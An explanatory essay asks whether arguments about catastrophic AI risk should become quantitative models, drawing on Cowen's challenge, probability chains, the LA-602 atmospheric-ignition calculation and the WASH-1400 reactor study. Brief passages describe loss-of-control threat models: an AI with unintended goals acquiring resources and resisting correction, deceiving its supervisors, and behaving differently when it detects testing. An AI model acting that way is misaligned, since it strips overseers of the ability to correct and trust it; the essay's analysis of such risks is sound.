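# Should arguments about catastrophic AI risk be turned into quantitative integrated models?

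## The demand for a formal model of AI catastrophe

A risk model is a quantitative model that estimates how likely a harm is, how large it would be, or both. Engineers build them for nuclear reactors, and economists and climate scientists build them for global warming. Many are integrated models, which join parts from several fields so that the output of one part is the input of the next. People who warn that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity have argued mainly in prose. Whether they should turn their arguments into models became a public dispute in May 2023, when Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk that they had never produced one.

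### Cowen's challenge and the first replies

Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end. He said that in some twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* transcribes the passage ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). He compared AI risk with COVID and climate change. Both fields have many models, some fitted to data, and a skeptic can at least inspect their assumptions and check their output against events.

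Cowen had made the same request in writing a month earlier, in response to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argued that competition would favor AI systems that gain power at human expense. In a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models and that Hendrycks should have used one before reaching such an extreme conclusion. In a column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) carried that November, he added that AI pessimism lacks the peer-reviewed research that supports climate arguments. He also wrote there, in some tension with his demand for a model, that existential risks are very hard to estimate in the abstract and that people make more progress on a specific question in a real setting.

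The dispute involved policy from the start. The episode description that Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* accuses people worried about AI of being too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. Cowen accepts that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and in July 2026 he signed a statement saying so, which a Cato Institute podcast discussed. He wants a model of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

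That path has two main branches. One is misuse, in which a government, group or individual uses an AI system to make weapons, attack infrastructure or seize power. The other is loss of control. Developers cannot yet reliably determine what goals an AI system will pursue, and competition pushes them to deploy systems anyway. A system with unintended goals would have reason to acquire resources and resist correction, since both help with almost any goal. If the system were capable enough and people reacted too late, they could lose the power to decide their own future, or die.

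Models of parts of this argument already existed when Cowen spoke. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), by a team that included David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, had mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements in software that accepts probability estimates. A commenter under the forum post pointed to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied six probabilities to estimate a risk of roughly 5 percent, though the commenter doubted that Cowen would like it. Others mentioned forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson of when AI could automate the economy, but these do not go on to model deaths. One reader wrote a small simulation in which alignment (the fit between an AI system's goals and its makers' intentions) improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. He sent it to Cowen and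 reported that they both considered it cool but not actual evidence.

Some commenters rejected the request for a model. One called any mathematics at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". Another imagined an observer ten million years ago who wants a model, tested against data, of the danger that the descendants of chimpanzees pose to the descendants of ground sloths. No trend line available at the time would have shown that danger. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post from the following year, says that AI risk researchers mostly ignored Cowen. They thought the case was simple enough to make without a model, suspected that a modeler had so many free choices that they could get any answer, and did not expect to change his mind.

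Cowen's claim that there was "not a single model" was close to right in 2023 by the standard he took from climate and COVID modeling, that a model should connect to data, but it was wrong if a chain of six probabilities counts as a model. Much of the argument since then has come from people applying one or the other of these two very different standards.

### From an argument to a model

Even Cowen uses the word "model" loosely. In his Marginal Revolution post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), he judges the selection pressures on AI systems "relatively benign", with a caveat about military buyers. There, he uses the phrase "my model of the military" to introduce the claim that armies prize obedience. That is a plausible claim about a mechanism, but it includes no quantities.

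Formalizing an argument means writing it so that someone who rejects the conclusion can find the step they reject. The modeler names the events or quantities, states which depend on which, attaches numbers or functions to the links, and derives the result. For example, the sentence "competition will push companies to deploy unsafe systems" has to become an event (some company deploys a system with unintended goals before a given year), a condition (safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful), and a probability of the event given the condition. This work is slow; according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a text about automating the translation of written arguments into causal graphs, Carlsmith spent months formalizing his argument by hand.

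Risk analysts have a standard account of what the finished product should contain. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

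TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also gives a more familiar definition, in which risk is the expected value, or probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people and the certain death of a thousand both have an expected toll of a thousand, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick instead order the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting curve shows, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much.

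They also addressed a complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known American analysis of nuclear accidents: no list of scenarios is ever complete. They proposed adding an entry called "other" for everything the analysts had not thought of, and giving it a probability. They suggested estimating that probability partly from the fact that no such scenario had happened yet. This is some evidence for a mature technology but very little for AI systems that nobody has built, and "other" could have the highest probability on the list.

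Kaplan and Garrick reserve the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and use "probability" for a state of knowledge, so a probability can apply to an event that would happen at most once. A probability of 0.632 means being as confident of the event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) gives a mission to Mars as an example of a "one shot" case, and an AI catastrophe is another. On this view, scarce data are no reason to avoid probabilities, since without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

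Five kinds of model recur in the debates over nuclear, climate and AI risk, and they answer different parts of the three questions.

A bounding calculation makes every uncertain assumption as dangerous as possible and checks whether the disaster would occur. If it wouldn't, nobody needs to estimate its probability, but if it would, the calculation has settled little. Physicists used this method to ask whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

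Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to break an accident into component events, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, assign each event a probability, and combine the probabilities. Some of these probabilities can come from records of how often real pumps fail. PRA aims to produce the full set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequences.

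An integrated assessment model (IAM) links the economy, emissions, warming and, in some versions, damages. The best known is DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus. IAMs are better suited to estimating the size of the consequences under different policies than to estimating the odds of a particular catastrophe.

A probability tree splits one outcome into steps and multiplies together the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses the same arithmetic, but in the AI case there are no maintenance logs for any of the steps, so the numbers come from judgment. Carlsmith's model is a probability tree with numbers chosen this way.

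A theoretical model derives consequences from assumptions and may contain no data. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* offers a very small one in reply to Cowen. It starts from a textbook exchange economy in which consumers own fixed stocks of goods, trade at market prices, and always prefer more of any good to less. It then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI system that can also kill everyone else before trading starts and take what they own. The theorem is that an equilibrium in which the AI system kills everyone else always exists, and that no other equilibrium gives it higher utility. This is because the AI system consumes everything there is after the killing, and trade could not have given it more of any good.

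The post concedes that adding the option "feels almost like cheating". The model assumes that the AI system can kill everyone, which many skeptics dispute, and it leaves out production. A commenter objected to the second point, arguing that people who make things may be worth more to the AI system alive than the stocks of goods they hold. The model can't account for this because its goods simply exist. The theorem is weak evidence about the future, but it prompted an objection that an economist could work on, which is roughly what Cowen had asked for.

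### Ranges, chains and simulation

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the right values for the numbers in a model, while structural uncertainty is about whether the model has the right parts and the right links between them.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three successive steps, and a forecaster can say only that each step's probability lies between 10 and 90 percent, with every value in that range equally plausible. Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws a random value from the range for each step, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. The average product is again 12.5 percent, but half of the products fall below about 9 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them range from about 1.4 to 36 percent. The results are lopsided because a single low draw is enough to make the product small, so a large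 product requires three high draws.

All of that is parameter uncertainty. If there is a second, independent route to the same catastrophe, with three steps just as uncertain, the average risk rises to 23.4 percent, although no range has changed. If there is only one route, but whatever makes the first step likely makes the other two equally likely, a single draw sets all three probabilities and the average is 20.5 percent. The simulation cannot reveal either possibility, because it varies only the parameters within the structure its author chose.

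In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates ran this kind of simulation on a survey of 42 people, 14 of whom called themselves experts, who had estimated probabilities for steps like Carlsmith's. The headline result was a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Critics replied that this was a geometric mean of odds, which very low values drag down, and that the ordinary mean was 9.7 percent. The choice of average alone therefore changed the answer by a factor of six. The critics have the stronger argument, because someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent should act as though it were 10 percent. Bates's point about the shape of the results still holds, but only if, as he acknowledges, a catastrophe requires every step in a single chain.

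The ranges can come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts when data are missing, but experts' estimates about AI are unusually scattered. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an essay from the MTAIR project, gives the example of one expert putting the probability of a step at 15 percent and another at 80, a gap that would be uncommon between two meteorologists forecasting rain. Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. The essay describes an exercise in which superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and AI safety specialists agreed on many predictions about AI itself but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts to find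 out why they disagreed. An average of estimates this far apart represents nobody's view, and the MTAIR essay expresses doubt that a decision based on one would be credible.

### What a model could add

A risk model might be worth building because it can change what people believe or do. The MTAIR essay cites a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. After analysts introduced a model, 20 of 22 organizations agreed on one plan, and California wrote it into law. The example is encouraging, but it comes from advocates of modeling, and the parties in Santa Barbara already agreed that the platforms existed and would have to be dealt with. A model can also persuade a legislature even if it is wrong.

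A model is composable if its separately built parts can be checked, replaced and joined. The MTAIR team wanted "pieces that are each understandable, discussable and debatable", a phrase quoted in Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced artificial intelligence*. A security specialist could then correct the estimate for cyberattacks without changing the economics. Composability also partly answers Cowen's demand for tests, since nobody can test a model of human extinction on its final output, but some of its parts can be tested against data. Making the parts fit together is difficult, however. According to the MTAIR essay, arguments about AI risk often rest on incompatible concepts, and by some counts researchers hold as many as five partly overlapping worldviews.

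Both advantages have to be weighed against the risk of false precision, where a number looks better known than its evidence allows. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports the scholar Stirling's view that risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. Kaplan and Garrick would answer that the analyst should show the uncertainty, with a family of curves if necessary, instead of giving a single figure. That helps when a model's parameters are uncertain, but it helps less when its structure is. In the three-step chain, a careful analyst could publish the full range from 1.4 to 36 percent and a reader would still not know about the second route.

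## The calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicists designing the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start nuclear fusion in the air, and whether that fusion could spread around the planet. They used a worst-case, or bounding, calculation to conclude that it would not spread. That conclusion has held up, and they reached it without estimating a probability.

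Fission releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium, and fusion releases it by joining light ones. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion needs enormous temperatures, which a fission bomb would briefly produce. In July 1942 a small group of theorists met in Berkeley with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them, and gives the traditional account that they spent most of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. In that bomb, a fission explosion would ignite a heavy form of hydrogen such as deuterium. Teller asked what a fission explosion would do to the air.

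### What the physicists knew before the first test

Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1991 interview that the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller suggested that two nitrogen nuclei could collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer too when he returned. At Los Alamos, Teller then had Konopinski study the question in much more detail.

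Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date Oppenheimer's trip to the summer of 1942. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) puts it a year later, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's memory. Compton recalled in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer agreed on the need for more experiments, since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

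Historians know only part of what the physicists had written before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 16, 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but it remains unpublished. The best evidence is a technical history of Los Alamos that David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947. Hawkins says that early in the project the physicists gave the matter "the most careful attention" and found that air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, however hot the air became. At a temperature of 3 million electron volts (MeV), or about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. A fission bomb is hundreds of times cooler.

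Hawkins and Bethe both place calculations of the ignition risk before the Trinity test, but a different version of the story now circulates in discussions of AI. Jason Matheny, in a remark posted by CSET, the Georgetown University center he directed, said that physicists did the calculations showing ignition to be impossible only after Trinity. He added that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the probability as high as 10 percent. Bethe remembered Fermi's contribution as a joke, an offer to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Matheny is right that risks should be assessed beforehand, but the Manhattan Project is a poor example of people failing to do so.

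### The energy balance in LA-602

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602 after its Los Alamos report number, is the calculation that survives in full. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished it in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it can't have reassured anyone before the test, though its reasoning is probably similar to the reasoning used then.

A fusion reaction spreads through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures and divided one by the other:

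safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the ratio stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei meet, how often a meeting ends in fusion, and how much energy each fusion releases. For each nucleus it is

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and Q is the energy per reaction. The cross-section σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The ½ avoids counting every pair twice.

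Nobody had measured σ. The three physicists chose to overestimate the danger wherever they were in doubt, so they set σ at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters), about the full geometric size of the nuclei. This assumes that every collision with enough energy to overcome the repulsion ends in fusion. They kept σ at 2 barns even for slow nuclei in one version of the calculation, and in another they reduced it at low energies using George Gamow's formula for the chance that nuclei tunnel through their mutual repulsion. They set Q at 17.7 MeV, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei become magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), although many fusions would release less. With a constant 2 barns, the gain is about 420,000 × √T MeV per second for each nucleus, where T is the temperature in MeV.

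They also looked for other fuels. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases have more stable nuclei and would yield little energy. Hydrogen is normally scarce in air, but a bomb over the ocean could raise clouds of steam. They therefore checked reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen separately and found that these could not add enough energy to matter.

The heated air loses energy mainly as X-rays. It is so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and they radiate whenever a nucleus deflects them, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region. The electrons gain energy by colliding with the nuclei, but slowly because they are so much lighter, so they stay cooler than the nuclei. For each temperature of the nuclei, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy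 as fast as they receive it, which gives the rate of loss.

At the lower temperatures, losses exceed gains by a factor of thousands. As the air gets hotter, more nuclei collide hard enough to fuse and the margin shrinks. Just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), the safety factor falls to its minimum of about 1.6.

On its own, a margin of 1.6 would be thin for a calculation that contains an unmeasured cross-section, although "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overstates both σ and Q. More importantly, no bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV. In a small ball of hot air, the alpha particles would escape before sharing their energy with other nuclei. The paper estimates that they would travel about 57 meters, so the ball would need at least that radius and would contain about 3 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to 10 MeV would take roughly 4.6 × 10³²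 MeV. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to fission close to a million kilograms even if all the energy heated the air. The paper estimates that at most 1 percent would do so. The Trinity bomb fissioned a little over one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of about a hundred million.

The reaction that Bethe remembered Teller proposing, in which nitrogen turns into oxygen and carbon, needs a smaller ball. Oxygen and carbon nuclei have more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a radius of 7 meters would be enough. The safety factor is higher for this reaction because it releases less energy. But by the same arithmetic, the nuclei in a ball of that size would need only as much energy as a bomb of about 30 megatons releases. Nobody could build such a bomb in 1946, but the Soviet Union exploded one of 50 megatons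 in 1961. The argument from volume therefore weakened as bombs grew. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller anticipated this when they wrote that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it would waste less of its energy as radiation. Wiescher and Langanke report that some concern about ignition lasted throughout the testing program.

Inverse Compton scattering, by contrast, increases the energy losses as the ball of hot air grows. In a large ball, X-rays collide with electrons on the way out and usually pick up energy from them. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that this scattering would make a chain reaction impossible even with bombs far larger than any then under consideration.

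They were less confident on the last page than in the abstract. They thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They also warned that a reaction which stopped after a few hundred meters might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. Because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

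In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered. The results showed that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated the conditions under which a nuclear detonation would spread through an atmosphere or an ocean. They found that the Earth's air and seas could not sustain one under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium could burn, but only if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

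### Three in a million, or impossible

Many people know the episode through a number that comes from a 1959 interview with Compton, not from LA-602. The novelist Pearl Buck published the interview in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. As quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation put it slightly lower. A retelling in an addendum to Horgan's interview gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

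When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He believed Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. The interview itself is also in some doubt because, as Nautilus points out, many of Compton's remarks in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

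Bethe was probably right about the three-in-a-million figure, because a comparison between two rates of energy flow does not yield a probability. If Compton did mention the figure, he may have meant the level of risk he was prepared to accept.

I'd be wrong to extend that to Bethe's complete certainty, at least as a description of 1945.

Wiescher and Langanke note that nobody could yet call ignition impossible without measured cross-sections. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, Trinity, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to stress how much they had learned since. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, recalled that when the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere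 had ignited.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe's reply also leaves out the possibility of a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a safety calculation never gives the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability on the condition that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

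P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance of a mistake.

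Assuming that experts err only one time in a thousand is generous to them. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives are at stake. An unknown error could mean that a risk is smaller or larger than the published estimate, but when that estimate is close to zero, the risk can't be much smaller.

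Their main example is the particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Physicists reasoned from cosmic rays, which have always produced similar collisions in space, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 percent. The published figure would then be a fair guide to the risk only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, were below about one in a million.

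The collider's safety argument did have a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the planets that had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. This supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily miss mistakes, but it also shows that a mistake in a safety argument does not necessarily mean there is danger.

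Bethe's "simply impossible" sets P(X | A) at zero, so any remaining risk has to come from the second term, which is very small for LA-602. Even if the cross-section had been wrong by a large amount in the dangerous direction, a wartime bomb could not have heated enough air to ignite the atmosphere. An unknown reaction would have been more serious. To guard against such errors, Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, since one can still hold if another fails. The later measurements and Weaver and Wood's analysis provided some independent support of this kind.

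American designers expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954 to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the ingredients of the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the relevant theory. Their uncertainty was structural, because they could have varied every number in the model without learning about the reaction. They were also making a best estimate. If they had followed the rule in LA-602 of exaggerating every doubtful danger, they would have counted lithium-7 as fuel until someone showed that it was inert.

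A bounding calculation protects against omissions only to the extent that the people doing it think of the right possibilities. Wiescher and Langanke identify a reaction missing from LA-602. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turned nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s the tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. That reaction could not ignite anything, but its omission from LA-602 was an oversight.

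### A "Compton constant" for AI

Tegmark, who had helped correct the collider estimate, brought the Trinity story into the debate about AI in 2025. According to press reports that May, he called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI system, before building one. He estimated this probability at 90 percent for highly advanced AI. He argued that if several companies calculated the number and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for common safety rules.

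Asking companies to state their reasoning before they act is sensible, and a company that must publish a number will find it harder to rely on vague reassurance. But the name comes from the least reliable part of the story, the probability attributed to Compton, which probably had no calculation behind it. The physicists were confident because they had calculated an energy balance.

A figure of 90 percent also depends heavily on how much one trusts the argument behind it. Suppose a reader gives that argument an even chance of being sound and puts the risk at 20 percent if it is not. The formula from Ord and colleagues then gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 55 percent. A reader who puts the risk at 2 percent if the argument fails gets 46 percent. Both results are alarming, and both depend mostly on the reader's own judgment. In the atmospheric case, physicists could replace that kind of judgment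 with measurements.

The physicists could use pessimistic assumptions and still rule out ignition because they knew upper limits for the quantities involved. The masses of the nuclei fix the most energy a reaction can release, and the size of the nuclei gave a reasonable upper limit for the cross-section. Nobody knows comparable limits for the strategic skill or persuasiveness of a future AI system. A modeler who makes every uncertain assumption as dangerous as possible ends up assuming a system that can kill everyone, as in the model of a small exchange economy written in reply to Cowen. Disaster follows immediately from that assumption, so the calculation cannot rule anything out.

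Air also has few ingredients, so physicists could go through them one at a time. A catastrophe involving AI could come about through companies, armies, laboratories or computer networks, and no one has a complete list of the routes. LA-602 compared two quantities in the same unit, energy per second, but researchers have no agreed unit for comparing an AI system's abilities with the safeguards around it. And an AI system may act differently when it can tell that it is being tested, a problem physicists did not face with nitrogen nuclei.

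Narrower bounds may still be possible. If an AI system fails at much easier versions of a dangerous task, even with expert help and ample time, its developer has some grounds for saying it cannot do the harder one. Such a bound would apply only to that system and those tests, so the developer would need a new one for each more capable successor.

Physicists also had evidence from attempts to start a fusion reaction. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but that they later found this very difficult. If a carefully designed weapon could barely ignite the best available fuel, ordinary air was even less likely to ignite. The comparable evidence about AI is much less comforting, because companies are trying to build systems more capable than people and have kept making progress.

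## Reactor accident probabilities and nuclear regulation

Worst-case assumptions could rule out the ignition of the atmosphere, but not a disaster at a nuclear power plant. In 1957, at the request of Congress, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that about 3,400 people could die if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and its emergency cooling and containment building also failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, therefore needed to know how likely such an accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

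A 1965 revision estimated worse consequences because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a contractor to calculate the probability of a major accident and got estimates from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year. According to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, the lower estimate means that a reactor could run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC never published the revision. It understood that much of the error in the estimates came from accidents in which one cause disables several things at once.

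### Pumps, valves and shared causes

By 1971 aerospace engineers had developed better tools for this kind of problem. A simplified accident with invented round numbers shows how they work.

An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works. Suppose a small pipe breaks and drains cooling water from the reactor once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If emergency pumps replace the water, the fuel survives. Otherwise it melts, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stops. The tree then branches on whether the containment building holds.

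A fault tree supplies the probability at each branching point by working backward from a failure to its causes. Suppose the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can deliver enough water. A pump fails to deliver if its motor doesn't start (6 times in 1,000) or if its valve sticks (4 times in 1,000). At an "or" the probabilities add, near enough, so each pump fails once in 100 attempts. The plant loses emergency cooling only if the first pump and the second both fail. At an "and" the probabilities multiply, which gives one in 10,000. The event tree then combines the results:

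core melt = 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million per reactor-year

If the containment building fails in one melt out of ten, a large release of radioactivity has a frequency of one in 100 million.

But multiplying at the "and" assumes that the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely. The NRC history gives the example of two pumps that fail because a maintenance crew serviced both of them incorrectly. This is a common-cause failure. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a shared cause, which disables both pumps. Then

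P(both fail) = 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

This is about eleven times the earlier figure, and the core-melt frequency rises to roughly one in a million. A third pump would make the loss of emergency cooling a hundred times less likely if the failures were independent, but only about 7 percent less likely if the shared cause disables all three.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the unpublished revision. The AEC refused, but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed a team of 60 people who worked on it for three years. The NRC published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant.

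Rasmussen's team drew event trees for thousands of accident sequences. They took failure rates from nuclear plants and other industries where they could, and otherwise relied on expert judgment. Adding up the sequences gave a core-melt frequency of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one melt every 200 years for the 100 American reactors then expected by 1980. The team then estimated deaths from 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. Most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The worst accident in the study would kill 3,300 people soon afterward, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

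This was partly bad news for the industry, because core melts looked more likely than most engineers had thought. The executive summary instead emphasized how reactors compared with other hazards. It estimated that a hurricane would kill 1,000 or more people somewhere in the United States about once in 25 years, an earthquake once in 50 and an explosion once in 120. An accident at one of a hundred reactors would kill that many about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite.

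These figures cover only people who die soon after the accident. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the same summary gives 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, or several thousand in total. The summary describes them as hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers a year that would occur anyway in the exposed population. The charts show an uncertainty of a factor of five either way on the probabilities and a factor of four on the number of deaths.

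### The Lewis review and the regulator's retreat

Representative Morris Udall complained that the study had created a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely, but found the study "inscrutable", its statistics poor and its error bounds "greatly understated". The reviewers could not say whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they concluded that its error margin of a factor of five was too small.

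The reviewers' harshest passage concerns common-cause failure. Control rods stop the chain reaction, and Rasmussen's team needed to estimate the chance that three neighboring rods would fail together. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one in a hundred rod failures has a cause that disables all three, they fail together once in a million attempts. The team had no good way to choose between these models, so it took the geometric mean, one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two figures is 500 times higher. Critics of Bates's survey on AI risk later objected to a geometric mean for the same reason.

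NRC staff estimated a smaller correction from operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, testers had found the entire rapid-shutdown system out of order once, at a reactor in Germany. From this case, the staff estimated a failure probability four to five times the one in WASH-1400.

The reviewers also examined a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The fire spread along electrical cables and disabled safety systems meant to back each other up, and operators saved the reactor by improvising. WASH-1400 had not treated fire as an important way for accidents to start. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. They assumed that the last four pressure-relief valves had failed at a random time, but the valves had used up their shared supply of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues compared this to seeing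 a car go 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one. A better estimate of the failure rate would not have corrected the mistake, because the model's structure was wrong.

The physicist Frank von Hippel went further than the other reviewers. He doubted that anyone could use the method on something as complex as a reactor to show with confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. Several hundred reactor-years without a melt could show only that melts did not happen every few decades at a typical plant. The study's figure was almost a hundred times lower, and all of that difference depended on the trees.

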